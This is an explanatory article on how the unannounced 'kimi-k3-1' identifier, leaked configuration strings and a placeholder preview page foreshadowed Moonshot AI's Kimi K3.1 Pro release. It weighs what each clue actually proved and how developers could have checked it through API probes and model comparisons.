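# The "kimi-k3-1" identifier in Moonshot AI's API, September 2026

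## Moonshot, Kimi K3 and how an API names its models

On 28 September 2026, developers reported finding the name "kimi-k3-1" in the model registry of Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company. The registry is Moonshot's internal table of the models its servers can run. Moonshot had not announced a model of that name. On 24 October it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 正式发布*. Readers can now compare what people inferred from the name with the released model.

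The leaked setting is informative only where it differs from Kimi K3, the model Moonshot was already selling in September 2026. IT之家's *月之暗面最强 AI* (2026) still described K3 as the company's flagship four days before the setting was found.

### Kimi K3 in September 2026

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, according to Sing Tao Headline's *国产AI月之暗面Kimi K3面世 效能直逼Claude与GPT 成本仅1/3 一文看清中国AI最新模型* (2026). By mid-June 2026 the company's annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million. More than 70% of that came from its API, through which developers pay to send requests from their programs to its models. These developers are also the people most likely to notice a new name on Moonshot's servers.

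Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, a unit of text that is often part of a word, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called experts. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts the number of active parameters at an estimated 50 billion. Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 trailed the best closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that K3 scored 57 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

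K3 is an open-weight model, so people outside Moonshot can download its trained parameters (the "weights") and run them on their own machines. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July and published them that day. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* points out that the licence is Moonshot's own rather than a standard open-source one, though press reports often call K3 "open source". Few people own the hardware for a model of this size, so most developers pay Moonshot or another company that hosts the weights for access.

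The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request. K3's is 1,048,576 tokens (2^20), which Moonshot usually rounds to "1M". The window can hold a large codebase or several long books.

Moonshot charges for K3 by the token. am730's *月之暗面開放公眾使用Kimi K3* gives the prices per million tokens as 20 yuan for input (what the developer sends), 2 yuan for cached input and 100 yuan for output (what the model writes). Customers who pay in dollars see $3, $0.30 and $15. Input counts as cached when a request begins with the same text as a recent one, which lets the server reuse earlier work.

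If a developer sends 200,000 tokens of program code with a question and gets 5,000 tokens back, the input costs 4 yuan and the output 0.5 yuan, for a total of 4.5 yuan. A second question about the same code, now cached, costs 0.4 yuan for input and again 0.5 yuan for output, for a total of 0.9 yuan. These totals leave out a one-time charge for writing text into the cache, which Moonshot AI lists in a version of its quickstart guide, *Kimi K3*, from after K3.1's release.

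### Thinking effort, and when it changed

K3 reasons before it answers, and developers cannot switch this off. They can control how much it reasons by setting the thinking effort in each request's `reasoning_effort` field. Moonshot AI said in its launch-time documentation, *Thinking Effort*, that lower levels would use fewer reasoning tokens and return answers sooner, and recommended them for light work such as classification, rewriting and simple questions.

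K3 launched with "max" as its only reasoning effort level, and Moonshot promised to add "low" and "high" in later updates. Moonshot AI's *Reasoning Effort*, a later version of the documentation, lists all three, with max as the default. It is undated, so it doesn't show whether K3 already had all three levels in late September. A leaked K3.1 setting with three levels would point to a new feature if K3 still had only one level then, but not if it already had three.

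The change came between late July and 11 September. Release notes from about 17 July for a third-party coding tool, reproduced in NewReleases' *npm @earendil-works/pi-coding-agent 0.80.10*, include a fix to make the tool offer only the max thinking level for K3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, from late July, also gives max as the only current level. On 11 September, Moonshot AI announced another model, K2.8 Preview, in *What's New*, the dated log of its coding product Kimi Code, and described the model's thinking levels as the same as K3's: low, high and max.

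Two other sources offer only weak support for an earlier date. According to the same log's 16 July entry for K3, the model "now supports" all three levels. That contradicts the launch post of the same day, so Moonshot must have edited the entry afterwards. The description that accompanies the downloadable weights also lists three levels, but Moonshot can revise that text at any time, so it doesn't prove that the levels existed on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Platform Changelog* has no entry for the change.

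The exact day is unknown, but 11 September is a safe latest date, 17 days before the discovery on 28 September. By then K3 accepted low, high and max and had a window of 1,048,576 tokens. A K3.1 entry with the same values could equally describe a finished new model or be a copy of K3's entry with the name changed.

The default level is a weaker guide because it varies by product. K3 defaults to max on the general API but to high in Kimi Code, at least in the late-November version of Moonshot AI's *Model Configuration* for the latter.

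### How a request names its model

A request to the API is a short piece of structured text. The developer's program sends it to Moonshot's server together with a secret key that identifies the account. A minimal one for K3 looks like this:

```json
{
  "model": "kimi-k3",
  "reasoning_effort": "low",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Which river flows through Vienna?"}
  ]
}
```

The string after `"model"` is the model identifier, and nothing else in the request tells the server which model to run. Spelling counts. If the server has no model under that string, it returns error 404, the standard web code for "not found". Moonshot gives two possible reasons for this error: the model does not exist, or the account has no access to it. Retirement produces the error too. On 31 August 2026 Moonshot withdrew kimi-k2.5 and its whole moonshot-v1 series, and requests for them have returned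 404 since. (What a developer can learn by sending guessed names is a matter for the find itself.)

An identifier is a label, and one model can have several. Handy AI's *Model Drop* lists K3 as kimi-k3 on Moonshot's API and as moonshotai/kimi-k3 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. On Kimi Code, a subscription service, K3 is available as k3 and as k3-256k, which has a smaller context window.

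The model behind an identifier can also change. When Moonshot brought K2.8 Preview to Kimi Code on 11 September, it kept the old identifier, kimi-for-coding, so that customers would not have to change anything. Someone who watched only the identifiers would have missed the new model. If a request to Kimi Code contains a mistyped identifier, the server falls back to K2.8 Preview with thinking switched off instead of returning an error. A reply from Kimi Code to a request with an unfamiliar identifier therefore does not prove that a model of that name exists.

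Moonshot's earlier point releases on the general API have a dot in their identifiers, as in kimi-k2.5 and kimi-k2.6, while "kimi-k3-1" has a hyphen in that place. The difference may be trivial, but it is a small reason to doubt that this was the name customers would eventually use.

### The public list and the registry behind it

Moonshot AI's *List Models* documents a call to `/v1/models` that returns the currently available models. The company advises developers to make this call before sending their first request. The reply consists of an `object` field, which is always "list", and a `data` field, which holds one record of eight fields per model. In the table below, the identifier and owner are Moonshot's own examples, and the context length and three capability flags follow from K3's published specifications.

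| Field | Meaning | Value for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | the model identifier | kimi-k3 |
| `object` | the type of record, always "model" | model |
| `created` | when the model was created, as a Unix timestamp (seconds since the start of 1970) | not documented |
| `owned_by` | the model's owner | moonshot |
| `context_length` | the context window, in tokens | 1048576 |
| `supports_image_in` | whether the model accepts images | true |
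| `supports_video_in` | whether the model accepts video | true |
| `supports_reasoning` | whether the model can think before answering | true |

The `created` field looks like the most useful one for dating an unannounced model, but Moonshot does not define it closely. It could refer to the day training ended or the day an engineer added the record. Numbers in such a record can also be placeholders, provisional values that fill a field until someone supplies the real one. An earlier version of Moonshot AI's *List Models* includes a sample record for kimi-k2.5 in which the creation time and the context length are both 123. These are easy to recognize as placeholders because a context window of 123 tokens is implausibly short, but a more realistic value would be harder to spot.

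The record also has no field for price, number of parameters, release date or thinking effort. `supports_reasoning` can only be true or false, so even a complete public record for K3.1 could not have shown whether the model had one effort level or three, and claims about effort levels had to come from another source.

Moonshot must also keep a registry, a fuller table of models than the public list. It does not publish the registry, so the layout has to be inferred, but the rules for Kimi Code give a fair idea of the contents. For each identifier, the registry must record which subscription plans may use the model, how fast a request uses up the customer's quota, and how to handle effort values from other companies' tools (a request for "medium" gets high). If a customer asks for K3 with thinking off, the servers pass the request to K2.8 Preview instead. All of this depends on the identifier,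 and none of it appears in the public list's eight fields.

The registry can also contain a model that the public list omits, and that model can work for some accounts. Moonshot has good reason to keep the two separate, because programs use the list too. Since 17 July, Kimi Code has automatically fetched the latest model list for customers who use an API key, so they can use new models without changing anything. An unannounced model on such a list could appear in customers' menus within hours.

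Moonshot has not explained why it would enter a model in its API before announcing it, but the main reason is probably testing. Engineers want to try a model on the same servers and through the same steps that customers' requests will take, and the model needs an identifier for that. TMTPost's *实测Kimi K3* reports that the company quietly put K3 online on the evening of 16 July and announced it some hours later. Before that, an anonymous model called "Kivine" had appeared on Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, and developers guessed that it was K3. If they were right, outsiders were already using K3 under a name that didn't identify it.

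Billing is another reason. The first paid request needs a price, so the price has to be in the system before launch day. Such data easily goes wrong. The third-party coding tool that had to correct K3's effort levels around 17 July also had to correct its K3 prices in the same release.

Moonshot wrote at K3's launch that it was working with inference partners (companies that run its models on their own hardware) and the maintainers of open-source software to settle technical details. A partner that wants to check its copy of a model against Moonshot's needs an identifier that works for its account and returns 404 for everyone else. Moonshot's two explanations of that error are consistent with this arrangement.

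An entry made for any of these purposes can be incomplete. A test needs a working name and a context limit but not a final price, and the name can still change before customers see it.

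## Two earlier signs: an unsourced list in July and configuration strings in September

The name Kimi K3.1 had circulated for two months before anyone found "kimi-k3-1" in the registry. A user of the social network X listed the model's supposed improvements in July. Another user posted text from Moonshot's servers on 23 September, five days before the registry find.

### The post of 26 July

On 26 July 2026, X user @Mr_Salio published a post titled "Kimi K3.1 Leak". The user claimed that K3.1 would have faster inference (running a trained model), better token efficiency and fewer wasted reasoning steps. @Mr_Salio also claimed that it would outperform Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on some tasks and that its weights would still be open. The post included no source, screenshot, number or date.

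K3 was ten days old at the time, and an outsider who had followed its launch could have written most of this list. The wasted reasoning steps are one example. K3 still had only its max effort level, so it reasoned at length about everything, and users could see that on their bills. The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by having them draw a pelican on a bicycle. According to ndurner's *Kimi K3 released*, the drawing cost Willison 25 cents with K3. At $15 per million output tokens, 25 cents pays for roughly 16,700 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost 48.55 cents at its max level but only 10.55 cents at medium, and K3's users could not choose a lower level.

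Once Moonshot added the low and high levels it had promised for K3, users could shorten the model's reasoning by changing one word in a request. That would have given them something like the promised improvement even if K3.1 had never existed.

Open weights were an equally safe guess, because Moonshot AI was due to release K3's weights the next day and had a public countdown on Hugging Face, where it publishes its models. The company had also published the weights of K2.6, an earlier model, in April.

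The comparison with Claude Opus 5 is bolder, but it covers only "some tasks". @Mr_Salio named no task, so a single favourable benchmark out of dozens would have made the claim true. A model can trail another overall and still beat it on one benchmark. At launch, K3 ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index, but ndurner reports that it came first on a creative-writing benchmark, comfortably ahead of Sol.

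Readers are most likely to find the post described on a vendor's blog, but that account is not very reliable. The blogger did not recognise the names Fable and Mythos, which @Mr_Salio had used. Both are Anthropic models, and Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) had compared K3 with Fable nine days before the post, so knowing the names was no sign of inside knowledge. The blog also says K3 has a Modified MIT licence, but SemiAnalysis noted that the weights came with Moonshot's own licence.

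@Mr_Salio correctly gave the version number as K3.1. Moonshot had gone from K2 to K2.5 and K2.6, so K3.5 would have been a reasonable guess for the next model. But many people inventing a successor to K3 would also call it K3.1, so the correct number is only slight evidence of a real source.

### How a web page learns which models exist

The September strings came from responses in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format in which every value has a name. The sample API request for K3 shown earlier is also in JSON.

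A chat website is largely a program that the visitor's browser downloads and runs. The program has to show a menu of models. Requesting the menu from the server each time someone opens the page is more convenient than writing it into the program, because developers can then add or remove models without publishing a new version. The server returns a configuration response, which lists the models, their labels, the modes each one offers, and switches that turn features on or off.

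Every visitor's browser gets such a reply because it needs one to draw the menu, and the reply may well contain more than the menu shows. An engineer preparing a launch can add the new model to the configuration early with its switch off, turn the switch on for a few colleagues to test it, and turn it on for everybody on launch day. If the server does not filter the list for ordinary visitors, their browsers receive the new entry before launch but leave it out of the menu.

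In that case, only a program on the visitor's own computer hides the model. All major browsers include developer tools that show each response in full, so a visitor can read the entry without breaking into anything.

Such an entry might look like the one below. The values follow the reported strings, but the field names, the layout and the `enabled` switch are invented for illustration.

```json
{
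  "model": "k3d1-agent",
  "effort_levels": ["low", "high", "max"],
  "context_option": "Extra Long",
  "modes": ["agent", "swarm"],
  "enabled": false
}
```

### The strings of 23 September

@MaxForAI posted the strings on X on 23 September. The next day, IT之家 described them as coming from Moonshot's "internal" JSON or API responses. The strings included model names such as "k3d1-agent", an agent mode, application scenarios and configuration switches.

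"Internal" may be misleading, because the contents of the responses look more like the configuration of Kimi's chat site than like a secret file. IT之家 does not say which address they came from. "Extra Long" reads like a menu label, whereas Moonshot's API gives context length as a number. TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K2.6 on Kimi Chat and APIs* (2026) lists four choices on the site's menu in April: K2.6 Instant, K2.6 Thinking, K2.6 Agent and K2.6 Agent Swarm. "k3d1-agent" would be a natural internal name for the K3.1 version of K2.6 Agent.

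The "d" in "k3d1" probably stands for "dot". Programmers often avoid dots in names because many programming languages give the dot a special meaning, and they replace it in various ways. Moonshot AI's download page for the released K3.1 Pro has the tag "kimi_k31", with no separator between the digits. So "k3d1" is a plausible way to write K3.1, though nothing in the reported strings confirms this.

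The other strings are easier to judge when set beside what Moonshot already offered.

| Reported for K3.1 | What Moonshot already had |
|---|---|
| Low, high and max effort | The same three levels for K3, by 11 September at the latest |
| "Extra Long" context, up to 1 million tokens | K3's context window of 1,048,576 tokens |
| Agent mode | K2.6 Agent, for research, slides, websites, documents and spreadsheets |
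| Swarm mode | K2.6 Agent Swarm |
| Search and batch tasks | Two of the stated uses of K2.6 Agent Swarm |

In swarm mode, a central model splits a job into parts, assigns them to many copies of an agent that work at the same time, and combines the results. Moonshot had already been offering this for months, though it may sound like a major feature of a new model. MPost's *The Rise Of Agent Swarms* gives the limits as 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6.

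Every setting in the reported strings matched an existing product, so the entry could have been an old one with the name changed. Moonshot had tripled the number of sub-agents from one point release to the next, so a limit of, say, 600 would have revealed something about K3.1 that outsiders could not have copied from an older model's description. A fourth effort level or a context window of 2 million tokens would have done the same.

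The name was new, however. If the strings were genuine, someone at Moonshot had prepared to offer something called K3.1 in agent mode. This does not show that the model was finished. An engineer can write a menu entry in a few minutes, long before training ends, and point it at an existing model to test the menu.

### The forecast of an October release

The technology site Wccftech reported on the strings the day they appeared. According to IT之家, Wccftech said that Moonshot was preparing K3.1 with three effort levels and estimated an October release. IT之家 gives no reason for the estimate, and none of the strings it lists contains a date, so the month must have come from another source or a guess.

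The month was easy to guess. K2.6 came out on 20 April and K3 on 16 July, 87 days later, and another 87 days lead to 11 October. A model that already has a menu entry is also more likely to be weeks away than half a year. K3.1 Pro appeared on 24 October, as forecast, but one correct month is weak evidence that Wccftech knew more than it had read on X.

Other outlets retold the story with increasing certainty. IT之家 wrote that K3.1 "may" support the listed features, although its headline already stated that the model would arrive the following month. At 13:21 on 24 September, five minutes after the news portal ifeng carried IT之家's report, DoNews published *月之暗面将推Kimi K3.1模型，支持三档推理强度与百万级上下文* (2026), a summary that the site labels as machine-generated. It states that K3.1 "will" have the features and that the identifiers "confirm" that development is progressing.

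Wccftech, IT之家 and DoNews all based their reports on @MaxForAI's post, so their agreement did not corroborate it.

### What an outsider could have checked

Testing @Mr_Salio's list had to wait for the model's release, and even then most of the claims would be too vague to be proved wrong. "Better token efficiency" would be true of almost any successful update. A claim that K3.1 would need 30% fewer output tokens than K3 for the same set of problems would have been testable, because anyone could run both models and count the tokens.

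In principle, anyone could have checked @MaxForAI's strings immediately by opening the same page and searching the server's response for "k3d1". If an unconnected person had found it, forgery would have been very unlikely. A failed search would have been inconclusive, because Moonshot could have deleted the entry by then or the server could have sent different configurations to different accounts or regions. IT之家 doesn't mention a second search.

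A screenshot does not prove that the strings were real, because the developer tools that display a page's data also let the user change the text on the screen, and faking a screenshot takes a minute or two. The name K3.1 had been public since July, and the settings were all in descriptions of K3 and K2.6, so a forger in September could have put the strings together from available information. The September strings and the July post do not confirm each other, because @MaxForAI could have learned the name from X.

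Even so, the strings were much better evidence than the July list. @MaxForAI pointed to specific text in Moonshot's responses, so others could check the claim. They could also search for the exact spelling "k3d1-agent" elsewhere in Moonshot's systems. The next find came from a different place and had a different spelling. On 29 September, TechNode's *Kimi K3.1 identifier reportedly surfaces in Moonshot API registry* (2026) gave the name as "kimi-k3-1".

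## The "kimi-k3-1" identifier and the preview page of 28 September

Two signs of K3.1 appeared on Moonshot's developer platform on Monday, 28 September 2026. IT之家 reported that several developers had noticed "kimi-k3-1" in the platform's back-end model registry. The name had also passed a probe (a request to check whether the server recognises a guessed identifier), and developers could call it. Later that day, a notice for a model called "K3.1 or K3 11111" appeared on the platform, listing a context window of 1 million tokens and the same API price as K3.

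The identifier and the preview page had both surfaced by 21:42 Beijing time, when the news portal ifeng posted its copy of the report. IT之家 gives no time for either. It printed an image without a caption or credit after each claim, and did not name the developers or link to their posts. Readers therefore could not tell who sent the probe, what the request contained or what the server returned.

"Several developers" could mean that several people each sent a request and got an answer, or that several people shared one person's screenshot. A single screenshot is easy to fake. But any paying customer can send requests to Moonshot's API, so someone who falsely claimed that the identifier worked would have risked exposure within minutes. A hoax is therefore less likely here than with the strings of 23 September.

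### How outsiders could have seen the name

IT之家 does not explain how the developers saw the registry. They may have requested the public model list, which any customer with a valid key can do. In that case, Moonshot's server was listing kimi-k3-1 as a currently available model.

They may also have found the name on a web page. IT之家 calls it a "front-end identifier" in its headline but places it in the back end in the text. The front end of a website runs in the visitor's browser, and the back end runs on the company's servers. Both descriptions can be right. Moonshot's developer site has a Playground for trying out models, which probably gets its menu from the server, as the chat site does. A new entry in the registry would then reach the browser too.

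The developers may also have guessed the identifier. Anyone who had read about K3.1 on 23 September could have written a short program to try a few dozen spellings. On 23 October, IT之家 retold the story and wrote that the name's appearance in the registry showed that it had passed a probe and could be called. In September, the registry entry and the probe result had been reported separately. If the developers only sent a probe and inferred the registry entry from the reply, both claims rest on a single observation.

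The hyphen in "kimi-k3-1" is slight evidence that someone copied the identifier from somewhere rather than guessing it. Moonshot's earlier point releases use a dot, so a person guessing or forging the name would have tried a dot first. However, a program that tries many spellings would soon try the hyphen too.

The identifier "kimi-k3-1" also does not necessarily mean K3.1. w3cschool's *OpenClaw Moonshot 提供商配置指南* (2026), a guide to connecting the agent program OpenClaw to Moonshot, lists kimi-k2-0905-preview, kimi-k2-turbo-preview and kimi-k2-thinking among the company's identifiers. The part after "k2-" in these names is a date (0905 for 5 September) or a variant of K2. By the same pattern, kimi-k3-1 would be a first variant of K3, perhaps a test build or a second copy on other servers. Developers read it as K3.1 because they were already expecting a model of that name. The notice that appeared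 later that day made their reading more plausible.

### What the reply to a probe shows

A probe is an ordinary API request with the model identifier changed. At K3's prices, a probe with 20 tokens of input and 500 tokens of output costs about 0.05 yuan. According to a version of Moonshot AI's K3 guide from after K3.1's release, customers must have money in their account before they send requests. The minimum top-up is 10 yuan, which pays for almost 200 such probes, and new customers who verify their account get a voucher for 15 yuan.

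According to Moonshot's documentation, the server returns error 401 when the API key is missing, invalid, or from the wrong platform. Moonshot runs two platforms. The Chinese documentation on platform.kimi.com directs requests to api.moonshot.cn, and the English documentation on platform.kimi.ai directs them to api.moonshot.ai. Moonshot warns that keys for one do not work on the other. A developer who requested kimi-k3-1 from api.moonshot.cn with a key from platform.kimi.ai would therefore get a 401 whether or not kimi-k3-1 existed. IT之家 does not say on which platform the name worked.

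A 404 is more ambiguous, because the model may not exist or the account may not have access to it. Moonshot advises customers who get this error to check their spelling and their account tier, which depends on the total amount they have paid in. Two developers on different tiers can therefore send the same name on the same day and get different replies. Moonshot AI's documentation had the same wording in July, so these rules applied when the developers sent their probes.

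Customers run into this ambiguity even with models that are known to exist. In *请求为个人组织开通 Public API Endpoints 权限以调用 moonshotai/kimi-k2.5 模型*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asks for help with Kimi K2.5, which Nvidia also hosts. Every request failed with a message that the model might not exist or that the user might not have access to it. The user concluded that the account lacked a permission, but someone who knew nothing about K2.5 could have taken the message as evidence that the model didn't exist.

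The reply can also change within hours. On 21 October a user found the name "k3.1" in Kimi Code's configuration, according to Zimubang's *Kimi K3.1藏不住了* (2026). The same request returned a 404 that evening. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three days later, so the 404 did not mean that no K3.1 was coming.

| Reply to the probe | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 401 | Something is wrong with the key | Whether the model exists |
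| 404 | This account cannot use the name at this moment | Whether the model exists, and whether other accounts can use it |
| A normal answer | The server connects the name to some model | Which model that is |

IT之家 reports that a request using "kimi-k3-1" returned a normal answer. An outsider can learn far more from that than from an error, but how much more depends on the service, since Kimi Code has a fallback for unknown names. IT之家 says the identifier was found on the general API, where an unknown name should produce a 404.

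A careful developer would have checked this by also requesting a name that nobody could have registered, such as "kimi-k3-7". If the server had answered that request too, its answer to kimi-k3-1 would not have shown that the name was registered. A 404 for the made-up name would have meant that somebody at Moonshot had entered kimi-k3-1 on purpose. IT之家 mentions no such check and quotes no answer from kimi-k3-1.

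### A new model or K3 under another name

Even if the probe worked as reported, the name could still have pointed to K3, since one model can have several identifiers. Connecting the new name to the old model would have let Moonshot's engineers test billing, access rules and menus before K3.1 was ready, then switch the name to the new model later.

Asking the model what it is does not reveal its identity reliably. In Moonshot AI's *Which Model Are You?*, a conversation shared from the Kimi site, a user asks the chatbot how it knows which model it is. It answers that the information is in its instructions, and its reasoning cites a line that begins "You are Kimi K2.5". Moonshot inserts this line before the user's first message. If the company had given K3 the line "You are Kimi K3.1", K3 would probably have said it was K3.1. Without such a line, a new model might well give an old name from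 its training data.

A developer could instead have tested a setting that K3 lacks, such as the medium effort level that code from October listed for K3.1. If kimi-k3-1 had accepted "medium" on 28 September and kimi-k3 had rejected it, the two names would have had different settings. This test takes two requests, but its result is easy to misread. A server can accept "medium" and silently use another level, as Kimi Code does when it changes medium to high. An engineer can also add a level to the settings for a name that still points to K3.

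The best evidence would have come from comparing many answers from kimi-k3 and kimi-k3-1. One pair is not enough, because K3 gives different answers to the same question. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Many models let developers set the temperature to 0, which makes the answers nearly the same every time, but Moonshot fixes K3's temperature at 1. Different answers from the two names would therefore be expected even if both led to K3.

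So the developer has to compare averages. Say that K3 solves 60% of a set of problems, and that the developer sends 200 problems to each name. If both names lead to K3, the gap between the two scores will stay below the following value about 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.096

That is nearly 10 percentage points, so only a larger gap would be good evidence of a new model. With 2,000 problems per name, the threshold falls to about 3 points. If each answer takes 5,000 output tokens, the small test costs about 200 yuan at K3's prices and the large one about 2,000 yuan.

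A tester's chance of detecting a difference between kimi-k3-1 and K3 depended on the choice of problems as much as their number. In Moonshot's own results for the released K3.1 Pro, reported by IT之家, the model scored about 5 points higher than K3 on a test of long coding tasks, a gap that a tester with 200 problems would often miss. In a test of factual accuracy, the share of false statements fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. A tester with 200 hard factual questions would probably have noticed that drop, provided that kimi-k3-1 was already running something close to the finished model.

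Another kind of test can identify the company behind a model. Zimubang describes how an operator of the X account @aitrackerbot used it in October on Kibitz, an anonymous model on the Arena leaderboard. Each family of models has its own special tokens, which serve as markers, for instance to separate one speaker's turn from the next. If a user types the text of such a marker, the software may convert it into the marker itself, and the model then cannot repeat the text. The operator collected 11 strings typical of Moonshot's models and asked Kibitz to repeat them exactly. Kibitz made mistakes in both rounds, as other Kimi models did, while models from seven other laboratories repeated the strings correctly.

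This was good evidence that Kibitz belonged to the Kimi family. The same kind of evidence would have been useless for kimi-k3-1, because nobody doubted that a model on Moonshot's own server came from Moonshot. It also could not have distinguished K3.1 from K3, because according to IT之家, the two models have byte-for-byte identical token definition files and the same 16 special tokens.

Neither IT之家 nor TechNode mentions any test of this kind on kimi-k3-1. After 28 September, the identifier could still have referred to either a new model or a renamed K3. While the name still worked, a test costing 200 yuan and taking an afternoon might have shown which it was.

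### The notice of "K3 11111"

The second find was a notice on Moonshot's developer platform. IT之家 gives the model's name as "K3.1 or K3 11111" without explaining the "or". The page may have contained both names, or Moonshot may have changed one to the other during the day. Zimubang, writing almost four weeks later, gives one name, "K311111", and says it was visible only briefly.

"K3 11111" is most likely a placeholder, since no company would sell a model under that name. Someone probably filled in a form for a new entry, typed "K3" or "K31" and then held down the 1 key, as people do when a form requires a name that does not matter yet.

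If the name was a placeholder, the other values may have been left over from a copy of K3's page, which would have listed the same context window and price that developers saw.

IT之家 noticed this about the price and wrote that it might be a placeholder. The caution was justified, since K3.1 Pro went on sale in October at 13 yuan for input and 68 yuan for output. Nothing on the page suggests that Moonshot planned in September to keep K3's price and later changed its mind, though that is possible.

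The same doubt applies to the window, although IT之家 did not raise it. The figure of 1 million tokens and the phrase "same price as K3" could both have come from the same copied page, even though the phrase sounds more provisional. The figure was correct for K3.1 Pro, but a copied value would have been correct too, because Moonshot kept the window the same.

Even so, the notice added to the evidence from the identifier. The public model list has no price field, so the price must have come from somewhere else, most likely a page meant for customers. Someone had begun to prepare the part of the platform where Moonshot sells its models and had labelled the new one K3.1, which would not have been necessary for a test build of K3.

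The notice probably depended on the registry entry. A website can generate its pages from the registry, so one new entry can produce both a working identifier and a page describing it, sometimes with a delay. A delay would fit the order of events on 28 September. Automatic generation would also explain how a page with a name like "K3 11111" got onto a public site, since no one would have had to publish it deliberately.

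### From IT之家 to TechNode

The English-language site TechNode published its report at 14:55 Beijing time on 29 September, about 17 hours after ifeng's copy of IT之家's article. It cites PConline, a Chinese technology site, as its source. Everything TechNode wrote about the find itself was already in IT之家's article, so PConline had probably taken the story from there, which would put TechNode's report at least three steps away from the developers.

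TechNode's three-sentence report left out some important details. It did not mention that the name had passed a probe and that developers could call it, the one claim that readers with an account could have tested themselves. It also omitted the price, IT之家's related remark about a placeholder, and the name "K3 11111", so its readers would have had no reason to suspect that the page was unfinished.

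TechNode was more careful in other ways, writing that the details were unconfirmed and that Moonshot had neither announced a release date nor published documentation for K3.1. IT之家 had promised a release in the near future in its headline, but nothing in its article supported this. There was only a notice for K3.1, while Moonshot's guide for K3 covers access, effort levels, fixed settings and the handling of images and tools, all of which a developer needs to build on a model.

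The effort levels were reported in a more misleading way. On 24 September, IT之家 published a list of features that K3.1 might have, based on @MaxForAI's strings. The article of 28 September lists the same features, but introduces them with "expected to" and doesn't say where they came from. TechNode then wrote that "the surfaced information" also pointed to several reasoning levels.

IT之家 had attributed only the name to the registry, and only the window and the price to the platform's notice, but by that stage the three effort levels also looked like part of the registry find. Someone who read about the levels on 24 September and again on 29 September could easily have thought that a second source had confirmed them, when both reports went back to one post on X.

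None of these reports quotes a reply from Moonshot. When the company published a teaser video for K3.1 on 23 October, IT之家 mentioned the September find and again cited no statement about it. Moonshot had still not announced a release date, a size or a price. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because companies rarely comment on rumours about unreleased products, true or false.

### The reported details beside Kimi K3

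The table below compares IT之家's claims of 28 September with K3 and includes the origin that IT之家 gave for each.

| Reported for K3.1 | Origin given by IT之家 | Kimi K3 in September |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier "kimi-k3-1" | Model registry | "kimi-k3" |
| Name "K3.1 or K3 11111" | Notice on the platform | "Kimi K3" |
| Window of 1 million tokens | Notice on the platform | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Same API price as K3 | The platform | 20, 2 and 100 yuan per million tokens |
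| Low, high and max effort | None | Low, high and max effort |
| Agent and swarm modes, search, batch tasks | None | Moonshot already offered these with K2.6 |

Apart from the names, every entry again matches something Moonshot was already selling. The reports could still be true, because a point release usually keeps most of its predecessor's specifications.

IT之家 also reported one developer's interpretation that the effort levels might correspond to different allocations of computing power and different ways of billing. The levels may simply work as they do in K3, which doesn't need a separate billing model for each one. Moonshot charges the same price per token for K3 at every level, and a higher level costs more only because the model writes more tokens while it reasons. If a question takes 3,000 output tokens at low and 20,000 at max, the answer costs 0.3 yuan at low and 2 yuan at max.

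The new information was the names and where they appeared. The strings of 23 September had concerned agent modes like those Moonshot offers on its chat site. Five days later the name was on the API, where developers pay for each request, and on a page with a price. If both reports were accurate, Moonshot was preparing K3.1 for two separate products, which takes more work than adding a menu entry and makes an abandoned experiment less likely. The name's appearance did not show when K3.1 would launch, since a company can enter a name in its registry months ahead or on the morning of a launch, and the "11111" suggested that Moonshot still had work to do.

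## Serving code and a teaser video in October

The next sign of K3.1 came from outside Moonshot, in the public code of SGLang, open-source software that runs language models on servers. A change titled "Kimi-K3.1 support for the K3 chat encoder" appeared there early on 19 October 2026. It contained the first setting reported for K3.1 that K3 did not have. Four days later, Moonshot showed the name in a short video.

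### Why the software comes before the model

K3's weights are 96 files totaling about 1.56 terabytes. To serve the model, a program has to load them onto many processors, turn each request into input the model can use, and run the model's calculations. Many companies that host open-weight models use SGLang or vLLM, a similar project, for this. Umans, one such company, had no agreement with Moonshot and no early access to K3. Its *Kimi K3 from day zero* credits SGLang and vLLM with making it possible to offer K3 on the day the weights came out.

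Both projects had started well before that day, because K3's design broke many of the assumptions in their code. SGLang's developers worked with Moonshot and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). vLLM's *A Preview of Production-Scale Kimi K3 Support on vLLM* (2026), which appeared between K3's announcement and the release of its weights, reports that Moonshot told vLLM's developers how K3 was built and contributed a first version of the code. A few hosting companies then tried the unfinished software on their own machines. Moonshot and vLLM's developers both had to approve each company, which kept the unreleased model files to a small group.

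vLLM's developers had also asked Moonshot to announce K3 first and publish the weights later. A company about to launch a model keeps changing its products, API and documentation until the last moment, and an open-source project that has to finish on the same day is working towards a moving deadline. With two dates, the developers can test against the final files.

This order also makes secrecy easier, because once the company has announced the model, outside developers can write code for it in public without leaking anything. SGLang did this with K3. Its installation guide mentioned a public code branch called "kimi-k3" before the weights were released.

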